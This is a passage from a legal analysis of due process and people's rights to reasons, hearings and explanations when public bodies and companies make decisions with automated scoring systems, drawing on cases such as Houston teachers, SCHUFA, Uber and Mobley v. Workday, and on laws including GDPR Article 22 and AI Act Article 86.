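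The Court also said that financial cost alone could not decide which procedures are required. The balance determines how much procedure people get and when, but they must have some kind of hearing before they finally lose a property interest. An agency therefore could not abolish hearings by proving that they cost more than they save. Part of the purpose of hearings, the Court said in a later case, is to make people feel that the government has dealt with them fairly, and nobody has a good way to put a monetary value on that.

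### Reasons, a hearing, impartiality and judgment

Courts in Britain and continental Europe usually ask whether a public body has met particular duties, instead of weighing all the considerations together. The body should give reasons, hear the person before deciding against them, and be impartial. If the law gives it a choice, it must also use its own judgment and not apply a fixed rule without considering the individual case.

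The duty to give reasons is the hardest for software to meet. *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* (De Bellis, 2026, Italian Journal of Public Law) compares how eleven legal systems would treat an imaginary case. A tax authority demands more tax and a penalty from someone whose income and tax are the same as the year before, and the only reason it gives is that an algorithm has detected fraud. National experts expected the demand to fail nearly everywhere, but on different grounds. In Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, a court would annul it for lack of reasons. A British court would probably do the same, although Britain has no general duty to give reasons and judges derive one from fairness. In Germany and Estonia, the problem would be lack of evidence, because the authority would have to prove that the taxpayer owed the money. Requiring that proof helps protect people from what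 happened under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which left welfare recipients to disprove debts that a computer had calculated from averaged income.

Software can also give a reason that does not explain the decision. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini's conclusion to the same comparative project, gives the example of a website that refuses a payment with the message that the applicant is not entitled to it. Nearly all of the legal systems would treat this as unlawful. The Dutch courts expect an authority to explain what part the algorithm played, which data the authority chose to use and how those data led to the result.

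Legal systems differ on whether an authority may add reasons for its decision after somebody has sued. English courts sometimes accept such reasons, but Italian and Spanish courts generally do not, because they judge a decision as it stood when the authority made it. The stricter rule seems better suited to language models, which can write a fluent justification for almost any result in a few seconds. If the authority may add reasons in court, the applicant has to decide whether to sue before she knows what she is arguing against.

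The duty to hear a person means that somebody must consider what she says, including things that the software cannot process. German law explicitly requires officials to consider separately any comments or documents she sends that the authority's automated system cannot evaluate.

A decision made with software can still breach the duty of impartiality. The program has no personal ties to applicants, but the officials who choose it and decide how to use its scores may have targets of their own. They can also make the later hearing less impartial by pressuring staff to follow the score.

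The duty to use judgment applies whenever the law leaves the decision-maker a choice. A public body may have a policy, but it must be willing to listen to someone who has a reason to be treated differently, so a cut-off score that nobody may depart from breaches the duty. English lawyers call such a breach fettering discretion. Germany avoids the problem by allowing fully automated administrative decisions only where the law leaves no room for discretion. Britain is more flexible. Ferrari Zumbini thinks that a British authority need not have someone check each of thousands of routine decisions, but does need quality control, sampling or an appeal to a person.

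Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, adapted these duties to algorithms in three rulings in 2019 and 2020 on software that assigned schoolteachers to posts around the country. Italian courts treat the algorithm itself as an administrative act or document, so people affected by it can demand to know how it works, and judges can review it fully and ask for the source code. The Council of State also held that a person has a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, and that authorities should keep testing and adjusting their systems. It based the right on Article 22 of the GDPR, but one Italian scholar cited by De Bellis argues that the court went well beyond that article, because the article has several exceptions.

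These rulings give Italians strong formal rights, but access to the code does not help someone who cannot read it. Ferrari Zumbini warns that a mass of technical documents may not help people understand the system, and that they need a clear account of its logic. The rulings also did not concern fraud detection, where several other countries keep their methods secret to prevent evasion.

### What courts have done with automated scores

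American judges have decided some of the most detailed cases about software that evaluates people. The fullest treatment of a secret score is the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in the Houston Federation of Teachers' suit against the city's school district. The district rated teachers partly with software from the company SAS. The software compared the progress of each teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A score below −2 put a teacher in the lowest category. For several years, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal.

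SAS kept its code secret, even from the district, and the district never checked the scores. The teachers' expert had much more access than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes happened, but it would not promptly correct one. A correction would have meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

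The judge compared this with an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests found traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They could question the laboratory's director about its general methods, but an appeals court held that this was no substitute for checking their own results. The teachers were in the same position. The district was not entitled to dismiss people on the basis of a secret calculation, even though SAS was entitled to its trade secrets. The remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

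The district also argued that the score was only one factor and that a hearing officer could ignore it. But the district had set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it judged principals partly on progress towards it. The judge said it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would feel free to disregard the score. This part of the decision is the most useful for people who are told by an authority that a human made the final choice, because the judge looked at how the district used the score instead of at its formal status.

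The teachers' victory was narrow. The judge used "accuracy" to mean only that the software had used the right data and followed its own formula correctly. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the score measured good teaching. The Constitution requires only that a policy be a rational means to a legitimate end, and the judge held that even a blunt tool meets that test. England's 2020 grading formula would have been hard to challenge under this ruling, since Ofqual had published it. The ruling only allowed the teachers' remaining claim to go to trial, and it does not bind other courts. The parties settled in October 2017, according to Education Week (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said that in practice this ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's requirements.

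Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher on Long Island, got a New York judge to reject the substance of her score. The state gave her 14 points out of 20 for her students' growth one year, then 1 point the next, and labelled her ineffective. Her students' results had barely changed. In the second year, 61% met the state's standard in English and 72% in maths, compared with about 31% across the state. She had no way to appeal within the education department, so she sued.

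Much of the evidence in *Matter of Lederman v King* (McDonough, 2016) concerned students who were already doing very well. One child had a top score in third-grade maths, and the model predicted a score of 399 the next year. The child got 64 of 66 questions right, for a score of 377, so Lederman received 27 points out of 100 for that child's growth. One of her experts added that the model put 7% of teachers in the lowest category every year, however well the state's students did. The state replied that she was confusing achievement with growth. It said that 26 of her 32 students had done worse than similar students elsewhere, and that only three of the 100 teachers with the most similar classes had received the lowest rating. This is a reasonable defence of the model in general, but it doesn't explain how a teacher could go from 14 points to 1 while her students' results stayed about the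 same.

The judge called the method behind Lederman's score "indisputably arbitrary and capricious", as Woodruff (2016) reported in *Court rules in favor of teacher who challenged APPR score*. He applied New York's ordinary test for official decisions, which requires a sound basis in reason and regard for the facts. This let him look at the evidence about her score, whereas the Houston judge had asked only whether a rational official could adopt such a system. The New York judge limited his ruling to Lederman's score. He declined to rule on growth scores in general because the state had already suspended the use of the model in teachers' appraisals and created an appeal.

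Courts have been more tolerant of a secret score when it is only one factor among several. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had seen Eric Loomis's score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, before sentencing him to prison. The program's developer would not disclose how it weighed its inputs. The state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using such scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It also required written warnings about the program's limits, including its secrecy and the concern that it might overrate minority defendants' risk.

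The warnings give a defendant nothing to check. They also leave the judge to guess how far to discount the score, and afterwards it is hard to tell whether the score was decisive. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) would put less weight on whether software decides or only advises. For example, if a loan officer may approve only applicants with a credit score above 580, the officer signs the refusal of an applicant who scores 580 but does not make the decision.

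*K.W. v. Armstrong* went further than Houston on secrecy. Idaho used an automated program to calculate Medicaid benefits for adults with developmental disabilities and cited trade secrets when people asked how it worked. In 2023 a federal court held that this violated due process. According to De Bellis, the court ruled that applicants must have access to proprietary information about the assessment that feeds the program, and that the state must make sure they have someone to help them challenge the result. Many of the people affected could not have used the information without that help. De Bellis thinks an American court would be less likely to find a violation if software merely flagged someone and the agency then asked for documents before acting.

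A Dutch court dealt with secrecy in much the same way as the judge in Houston. The government used a system called SyRI to detect welfare fraud and refused to reveal its risk models, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague did not order disclosure, but without the models it could not tell whether the intrusion into people's private lives was justified, so it held that the legislation behind the system was invalid. An authority that keeps its models secret in these circumstances cannot keep using the system.

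### Technological due process

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that cases like these would strain the old law. She wrote that automated systems bring changes that "last century's procedural structures cannot manage" (quoted in *Challenging the Machine*, Landau and colleagues' report of their 2024 workshop). The law separates making a rule, which usually requires public consultation, from applying it to a person, which requires notice and a hearing. A programmer who turns a benefits law into code does some of both. A programmer who misreads the law has in effect made a new rule without consulting anyone, and the software then applies it to thousands of people. Colorado's benefits system contained hundreds of such errors.

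Citron wanted agencies to test their software, open it to public scrutiny and keep a record of the rules behind each decision. She also wanted hearing officers to learn how easily people trust a computer's answer. Her approach changes the cost side of the *Mathews* test. In the worked example, each hearing corrected one person's case. If one of those hearings uncovered a coding error behind 100 other wrongful cuts, and the agency corrected those too, a $20,000 expert witness would cost about $200 for each person helped. A court that looks only at the case in front of it will miss this saving.

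Landau and colleagues turned similar ideas into 17 recommendations for American government systems after a workshop in January 2024. They want agencies to tell the public before adopting a system, so that people can object before it harms anyone, and to test the challenge procedure on realistic cases before launch. Agencies should be ready to abandon a system that people cannot effectively contest. Contracts should stop suppliers from using trade secrecy to block a challenge, which might have prevented the problem in Houston. A system should also give the same output each time it runs the same case. Some language models would fail this requirement, as the repeated runs in the UK marking experiment showed.

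Their most demanding proposal is that, where a decision could harm someone, designers must choose a technique that the people affected or their representatives can understand. This could rule out the most accurate software. In the worked example, an understandable system with 800 errors would leave 300 uncorrected after both the letter and the hearings, whereas an opaque system wrong 2% of the time would leave only 200, even if nobody could challenge it. But an agency would need good evidence for the 2%, and challenges are one way it learns of its errors. The 200 people would also have no remedy, and they might well be the same kind of people every year.

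The recommendations have no legal force. Landau and colleagues hoped the government would build on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI to make contestability standards binding, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Ferrari Zumbini writes that his administration has cut back human oversight to speed up the government's use of AI.

Automation can still save money when people have a right to a hearing, because no court requires a hearing for everyone. This answers a common objection from people who favour automation, that it exists to avoid this kind of individual attention. New York told the Court in *Goldberg* that most people whose payments ended did not challenge the decision. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, which cost $50 each if officials make them and $1 each if software does. If 5% of people ask for a hearing that costs $300, the agency spends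 $1.6 million instead of $5 million. The saving disappears only if more than about 16% of people ask. Landau and colleagues would treat that many challenges as a sign that the system might need redesigning or scrapping.

The objection is stronger when budgets are fixed. The Court pointed out in *Mathews* that money spent on hearings for people who turn out to be ineligible may come out of other people's benefits. Challenges may also become more common as AI makes them easier to write. But a low rate of challenges does not prove that people are satisfied, because many poor claimants cannot afford a lawyer, take time off work or understand the forms. An agency can therefore save money by making its appeals hard to use.

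### Public bodies and private companies

Most of this law does not help people judged by a private company. The Court wrote in *Mathews* that due process limits "governmental decisions". If a private school had bought the SAS software and dismissed a teacher on the same secret score, she could not have brought the Houston teachers' constitutional claim. A driver suspended by a platform or a borrower turned down by a bank usually cannot bring such a claim either.

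Even a public body owes due process only to people who stand to lose something the law recognises. The Houston teachers met this test because they had contracts. Tennessee teachers who were denied performance bonuses because of a similar score lost their case, partly because a federal court held that they had no property interest in a bonus. Applicants for public jobs or university places generally have no legal entitlement to them, so in the United States Hanna would have a weak constitutional claim even against a state university.

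The usual justification for the distinction is that the state has powers that companies lack. A rejected borrower can try another bank, but nobody can choose a different welfare office. That justification is less convincing if the other banks use the same credit score. A driver suspended by a company can also lose most of her income overnight, the kind of harm that led the Court to require a hearing for welfare recipients. Due process does apply when a private party uses state power. The Court has required safeguards where creditors used legal procedures to take part of someone's wages or repossess their goods.

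Legislation fills some of the gap. In Europe, the GDPR covers banks and employers as well as most public authorities. The United States has separate laws for particular kinds of decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets people see their credit reports and dispute their contents. Discrimination law applies whether or not a decision is made with AI. New York City requires employers to tell applicants when they use automated hiring tools and to have the tools audited for bias.

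General laws on automated decisions have offered less. Landau and colleagues' *Challenging the Machine* reports that by March 2024 twelve American states had laws on profiling, the use of software to evaluate people from their personal data. Most let consumers opt out of profiling for important decisions, and a few let them find out how the profiling worked. But many did not cover credit or employment, and none gave people a right to challenge the accuracy of an automated decision.

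## When people must be told and when their rights begin

European law gives people more rights than those American profiling laws do, but only if their case meets certain conditions. The most important condition is usually how much a human took part in the decision. If Hanna's university is in the EU and its computer rejects her automatically, she can generally contest the result and demand that a person look at her case. If a tutor weighs the machine's mark together with her essay and then rejects her, she may have only a right to an explanation, and it is unclear whether that right has taken effect yet.

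### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. A legal effect changes someone's rights. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) gives cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as examples. Other effects count if they are about as serious. The GDPR's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Europe's data protection authorities added university admissions in their 2017 guidelines. Hanna's rejection would therefore qualify, but a low mark on a practice essay would not.

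Most of the arguments about Article 22 are over the word "solely". Under the 2017 guidelines, a decision falls outside the article only if a human was meaningfully involved, and "a token review" is not enough. Otherwise, any organisation could escape Article 22 by having someone click a button. The article still applies when an administrator approves a list of 300 automatic rejections with one click, but probably not when a tutor reads the essays and can admit students whom the software would reject.

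The guidelines also treat Article 22 as a prohibition, although its text gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions. On this reading, a university has to comply from the start, and a regulator can act even if no applicant has objected. If Article 22 gave only a right to object, a university could reject every applicant by computer and respond only to those who complained.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent must be freely given, so Hanna's would be doubtful if the university refused to consider anyone who withheld it. The contract exception is hard to use because the automation must be necessary. On a strict reading, a lender with 40 applications a week can't meet that condition,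 because its staff could decide them.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards. An organisation may use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, in an automated decision only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. This restriction could help Hanna if the university's software had processed information about her disability.

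These rights are of little use to people who don't know that a computer made the decision. The GDPR requires the controller, its term for the organisation that determines why and how to use someone's data, to disclose automated decision-making and give meaningful information about the logic involved. The controller must do this when it collects the data, in practice often through a paragraph in a privacy notice. No article expressly requires a rejection letter to mention that the decision was automated. People can also ask an organisation what data it holds on them and whether it makes automated decisions about them, which according to Rijo is how most people find out.

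The controller has a month to answer such a request and can take two more months if the request is complex. Hanna has only a few weeks to appeal, so she could use her rights correctly and still receive the answer after her appeal deadline.

### How a credit score became a decision

Many adverse decisions involve two organisations, one that calculates a score and another that acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because it only supplied information and the lender chose what to do.

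The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal, so the score already had a serious effect on the applicant.

The Court was also worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how the score worked. The ruling lets her demand one from SCHUFA, which has that information. It also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions to produce such scores lawfully.

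The ruling sets no threshold for how strongly a decision must draw on a score. A bank that rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the score. If it rejects 70 and can show that it approved the other 30 because of their income or savings, the answer is much less certain, even though the 70 may have been refused loans because of the score. A bank could also add a few weak factors mainly to make the score look less decisive. Courts would have to look at how staff actually use the score, as the Houston judge did with the teachers' scores.

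Hanna might be able to use the ruling against the company that made the marking software. If the university rejects nearly everyone whose mark is below 65, it draws strongly on the mark. But SCHUFA collected data and sold scores for its own business, while a provider that only runs its software on the university's instructions would usually be a processor under the GDPR, so the university would have the main duties. The ruling therefore applies more easily to credit bureaus and similar scoring businesses than to ordinary software suppliers.

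### Uber's suspended drivers

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The group objected to how Uber informed drivers, sent their data outside the EU and disconnected them from the app. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority led the investigation and CNIL assisted.

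Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers they flagged for possible fraud. Two of the patterns that could trigger a suspension were taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). But a driver might take a detour because a road is closed, or accept a trip and then find that the passenger has gone. A person who asked the driver might learn this before stopping her income. Uber also deactivated drivers whose customer ratings were too low.

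In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for incidents between 2018 and 2022. It found that no human had been involved in suspensions for suspected fraud or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). These decisions also had a significant effect, because a blocked driver can't earn anything through the app. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said of the drivers that "from one moment to the next they no longer had any income". The authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for its data transfers, so the 2020 complaint has led to fines of about €1.12 billion.

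Uber disputes both the facts and the amount. It said that its policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. The last claim contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. Records of who reviewed each case, and when, could settle that disagreement.

The other two points are weaker. A chance to dispute a suspension afterwards does not mean that a human took part in the original decision. It matters only if Uber can rely on an exception, such as necessity for its contract with drivers, and must show that it offered the required safeguards. Even a brief suspension can be serious for a driver who depends on that week's fares. In 2023, in a separate case brought by drivers, an Amsterdam appeals court rejected Uber's claim of human review for some deactivations,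 finding that the human role had been little more than symbolic.

On the size of the fine, Uber said that only a small number of drivers were affected and that it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud. Dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million a driver, therefore overstates the fine per affected driver. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, because a fine based on drivers' losses might be too small to affect how a company of that size behaves. The low number also weakens Uber's defence in one respect, because reviewing 126 deactivations carefully would have cost only €12,600 if each review cost €100.

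Uber said it would appeal, and Sterling notes that courts often reduce or reverse such fines after years of litigation. The decision is strong evidence of how regulators now read Article 22, but judges may read it differently. The fine also does not compensate the drivers for lost income. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. Some of the drivers lost work in 2018 and would be claiming for it at least eight years later.

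The EU's 2024 directive on platform work has since set a clearer rule. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. A driver covered by the directive wouldn't need to argue about whether a brief suspension is significant or which exception the platform is using.

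### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 22 leaves out people whose cases a human really considered, even if the human relied heavily on software. Article 86 of the AI Act covers many of them. It applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then get a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

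The two articles can apply to different people in the same recruitment. Suppose software ranks 500 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and invites ten people to interview. The person ranked 300th has a good argument under Article 22, because no human looked at her application. The person ranked 30th probably does not, because the recruiter read his application and rejected him. But the ranking may well have influenced the recruiter, so that applicant can use Article 86.

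Article 86 covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, apart from those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that decide on admission to education, evaluate students, select job applicants, end people's employment or assess their creditworthiness. The duty falls on the deployer, so Hanna would write to her university rather than the company that built the software.

A person has to ask for an explanation under Article 86, and getting one doesn't entitle them to a human review or a new decision. The article also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone subject to a solely automated decision will usually have to rely on the GDPR.

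Enforcement is also weak. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of certain articles, but not of Article 86. Member states can set their own penalties for breaching that article. A person can also complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems, which must take her complaint into account in its work but need not resolve her case. Some countries don't have a complete set of these authorities yet.

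### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, so the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the AI Omnibus in June 2026, and it appeared in the EU's official journal nine days before the old deadline. The main rules for systems listed in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027.

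The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus left under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives both dates but does not discuss which applies to Article 86. As written, the Act has given people the right to an explanation since August.

Article 86 applies only to a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rule that makes the listed systems high-risk is in Article 6, which is part of the delayed chapter. A bank could therefore argue that Article 86 covers no credit-scoring system until December 2027, because none is legally high-risk before then. Article 6 also lets a provider show that a listed system poses too little risk to count, and it would be odd if deployers owed explanations before providers could use that exemption. A customer could answer that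 Annex III already exists and lists credit scoring, and that lawmakers could easily have named Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it.

The other, more serious difficulty is Article 111's transitional rule for systems already on the market. If a high-risk system came into use before the delayed chapter begins to apply, the Act applies to its providers and deployers only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026, so a system launched that autumn would have fallen under the Act at once, but the amendment moved the cut-off along with the chapter. Every system in use today came into use before December 2027, so on a literal reading Article 86 does not yet bind anybody who uses one.

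A court might reject that reading, because no rights would begin on the date Article 86 starts to apply. It could hold that the transitional rule protects companies from redesigning old products, which has little to do with explaining a decision. This seems the more sensible policy, but the text more clearly supports the literal reading.

 Explaining a decision costs a deployer little, even when the system is old. The EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on the question.

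The transitional rule will matter long after 2027. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package*, the grace period in the Commission's proposal was meant to cover a whole type or model of system, not each copy. Under that approach, a company could sell an unchanged 2027 product to new customers for years without bringing it under the Act. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged, but there is no such deadline for private employers and banks.

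The delay also means that the right to an explanation may take effect before the duty to give notice. Article 26 will require deployers of listed systems to tell people when a system is used to make, or help make, decisions about them, but it belongs to the delayed chapter and does not apply until December 2027. Until then, even on the generous reading, a job applicant has a right to ask how AI affected the decision but may have no way of knowing that it did. She can still send the employer a request that cites both the GDPR and Article 86, and she loses nothing if one of them turns out not to apply.

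### The plan to loosen Article 22

The Commission also wants to change the GDPR through a separate November 2025 proposal, the Digital Omnibus. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could take the same decision.

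The second change matters more in practice. The lender with 40 applications a week could automate all of them, and rejected applicants would still have the right to ask for a human. Today, on the strict reading, they can argue that a human should have decided in the first place. If only 5% of rejected applicants ask, the other 95% would lose the human decision they are now entitled to on that reading. The Commission argues that humans can make almost any decision, given enough staff and time, so the strict reading leaves the contract exception with very little to cover.

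The member states' first draft dropped the change to Article 22, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed that removal. By June 2026 part of the change had returned. The draft mandate in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) again described Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its preamble stated that a human's ability to take a decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it. An organisation with several equally effective automated methods would have to use the least intrusive one.

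The Council agreed its final position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The public argument was mostly about cookies and the use of personal data to train AI. White's summary of the deal, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, does not mention Article 22. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported in early October that its political camps were still far from agreement. The two institutions must then negotiate a common text, and until they agree on one, Article 22 remains as it was when the Dutch authority fined Uber.

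### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain has already loosened its version. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed organisations to take significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they provide safeguards. They no longer need to show that a contract, a law or consent justifies the automation. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

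The safeguards are similar to the EU's. People can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. But the British law also requires the organisation to inform them about significant automated decisions it has taken about them. This is closer to what Hanna needs than a privacy notice she accepted months earlier. An English university could automate her rejection more easily than a Dutch one, but it would have a clearer duty to tell her about it.

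Rules from California's privacy regulator apply from 1 January 2027 to larger businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about jobs, pay, education, lending, housing or healthcare. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. The business must notify people before it uses the technology and, if they ask, explain how it used the technology in their case.

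People can generally opt out, but a business doesn't have to offer this if it lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. In hiring and admissions, a business doesn't have to offer either an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software only to assess someone's ability to do the job or the course, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. As a result, many of the people whom AI evaluators judge have no right to have a human decide or review their case. An applicant would find it hard to dispute that the software "works", because the employer has the evidence. The rules also don't apply to public universities.

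In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, a bill that would have strengthened protection for workers. It would have required employers to tell workers about AI systems that judge them, and barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, partly because he thought its notice requirements were too broad.

Colorado took a different approach in a 2024 statute. It covers any AI system that is a substantial factor in an important decision, so deployers cannot avoid it by adding a human reviewer. Deployers would have to tell people before the decision that they were using AI. After an adverse decision, they would have to give the main reasons and the AI's contribution to them, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the start from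 February to June 2026 after businesses objected to the burden, and lawmakers also considered replacing the statute. These rights may therefore have changed, and anyone in Colorado would need to check the current text before relying on them.

| Law | What triggers it | What the person must learn | Who must provide it | What she can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | That automated decisions take place, and the logic involved | The controller, which can include a credit bureau | Obtain human intervention and contest the decision |
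| EU, AI Act Article 86 | A significant decision based on a listed system's output, even if a human took it | On request, the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The deployer | Complain to the supervisory authority |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | The controller | Make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision |
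| California, from January 2027 | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | Notice before use, and an explanation on request | The business using it | Opt out or appeal, with exceptions for hiring and admissions |
| Colorado, 2024 text | AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision | Notice before the decision, and reasons if it is adverse | The deployer | Correct data and appeal |

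These differences matter most for the student whose tutor weighs the machine's mark before rejecting her. Under the British and Californian rules, the tutor's real involvement means she has no special rights. Article 86 would give her an explanation, and the 2024 Colorado text would also give her an appeal. A narrow trigger encourages organisations to involve people, which may prevent some errors. But it also rests on the assumption that a person who sees a score will judge independently of it, and the Greek marking experiment suggests that people often don't.

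### Whether the vendor is answerable

Most of these laws put the duties on the organisation that uses the software. A job applicant may deal with dozens of organisations that all use the same product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the recruitment platform Workday and got none. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday itself in a federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

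Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions and that it only supplies software. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but she let the case continue on the theory that it was the employers' agent. American discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers relied on Workday to reject some candidates and advance others on their behalf. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be an agent merely because an employer used its software to sort applicants, since the employer chooses the criteria.

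In May 2025 the judge let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join his age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Neither ruling found that the tools discriminated, and the judge could still find on fuller evidence that Workday was not an agent. But the rulings show that a vendor can't get such a case dismissed at the outset just by arguing that its customers are responsible.

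The agent theory and the SCHUFA ruling both reach vendors, but on different legal grounds. The European ruling lets a person demand information and safeguards from a company whose score largely determines the result, whether or not the score is biased. American discrimination law doesn't entitle Mobley to an explanation of any single rejection. He has to show a pattern, or an intention to discriminate, and he can obtain the vendor's evidence only through a lawsuit.

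A pattern is also much easier to find at the vendor than at any one employer. Each employer rejected Mobley once or a few times, which is unremarkable. If he had an independent 5% chance of progressing in each of 100 applications, the chance of 100 rejections would be about 0.6%, but with a 2% chance each time it would be about 13%, so the rejections alone prove little. But if the same model scored him for many of these jobs, the outcomes were not independent, and one fault could have caused all of those rejections without being visible in any single employer's records.

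## What an explanation must contain and whether it helps a challenge

American lenders must give reasons to applicants they turn down, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Derek Mobley would have had a right to those reasons if he had applied for 100 loans instead of 100 jobs. European law now also requires an explanation of many automated decisions, and courts have begun to settle what that explanation must contain. But an applicant can receive everything these laws require and still be unable to show that the decision was wrong.

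### What the law asks for

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell him that he can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires these to be the principal reasons for the refusal. If the lender used a scoring system, they must be factors that the system actually scored. It isn't enough to write that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or that his score was too low. The official commentary advises against listing more than four reasons.

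These reasons can contain very little detail. A lender may write "length of employment" without explaining whether the applicant's was too short or how much it counted. If the lender used a score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to the score and the key factors that lowered it. He learns where to look for a mistake, but he has to request his credit report to see the figures.

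The GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", which is broad and vague. Lawyers have long argued over whether this includes an explanation of one person's result. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, read the GDPR as giving people mainly a right to information about automated decision-making, without a substantive right to a detailed explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice went further and recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result.

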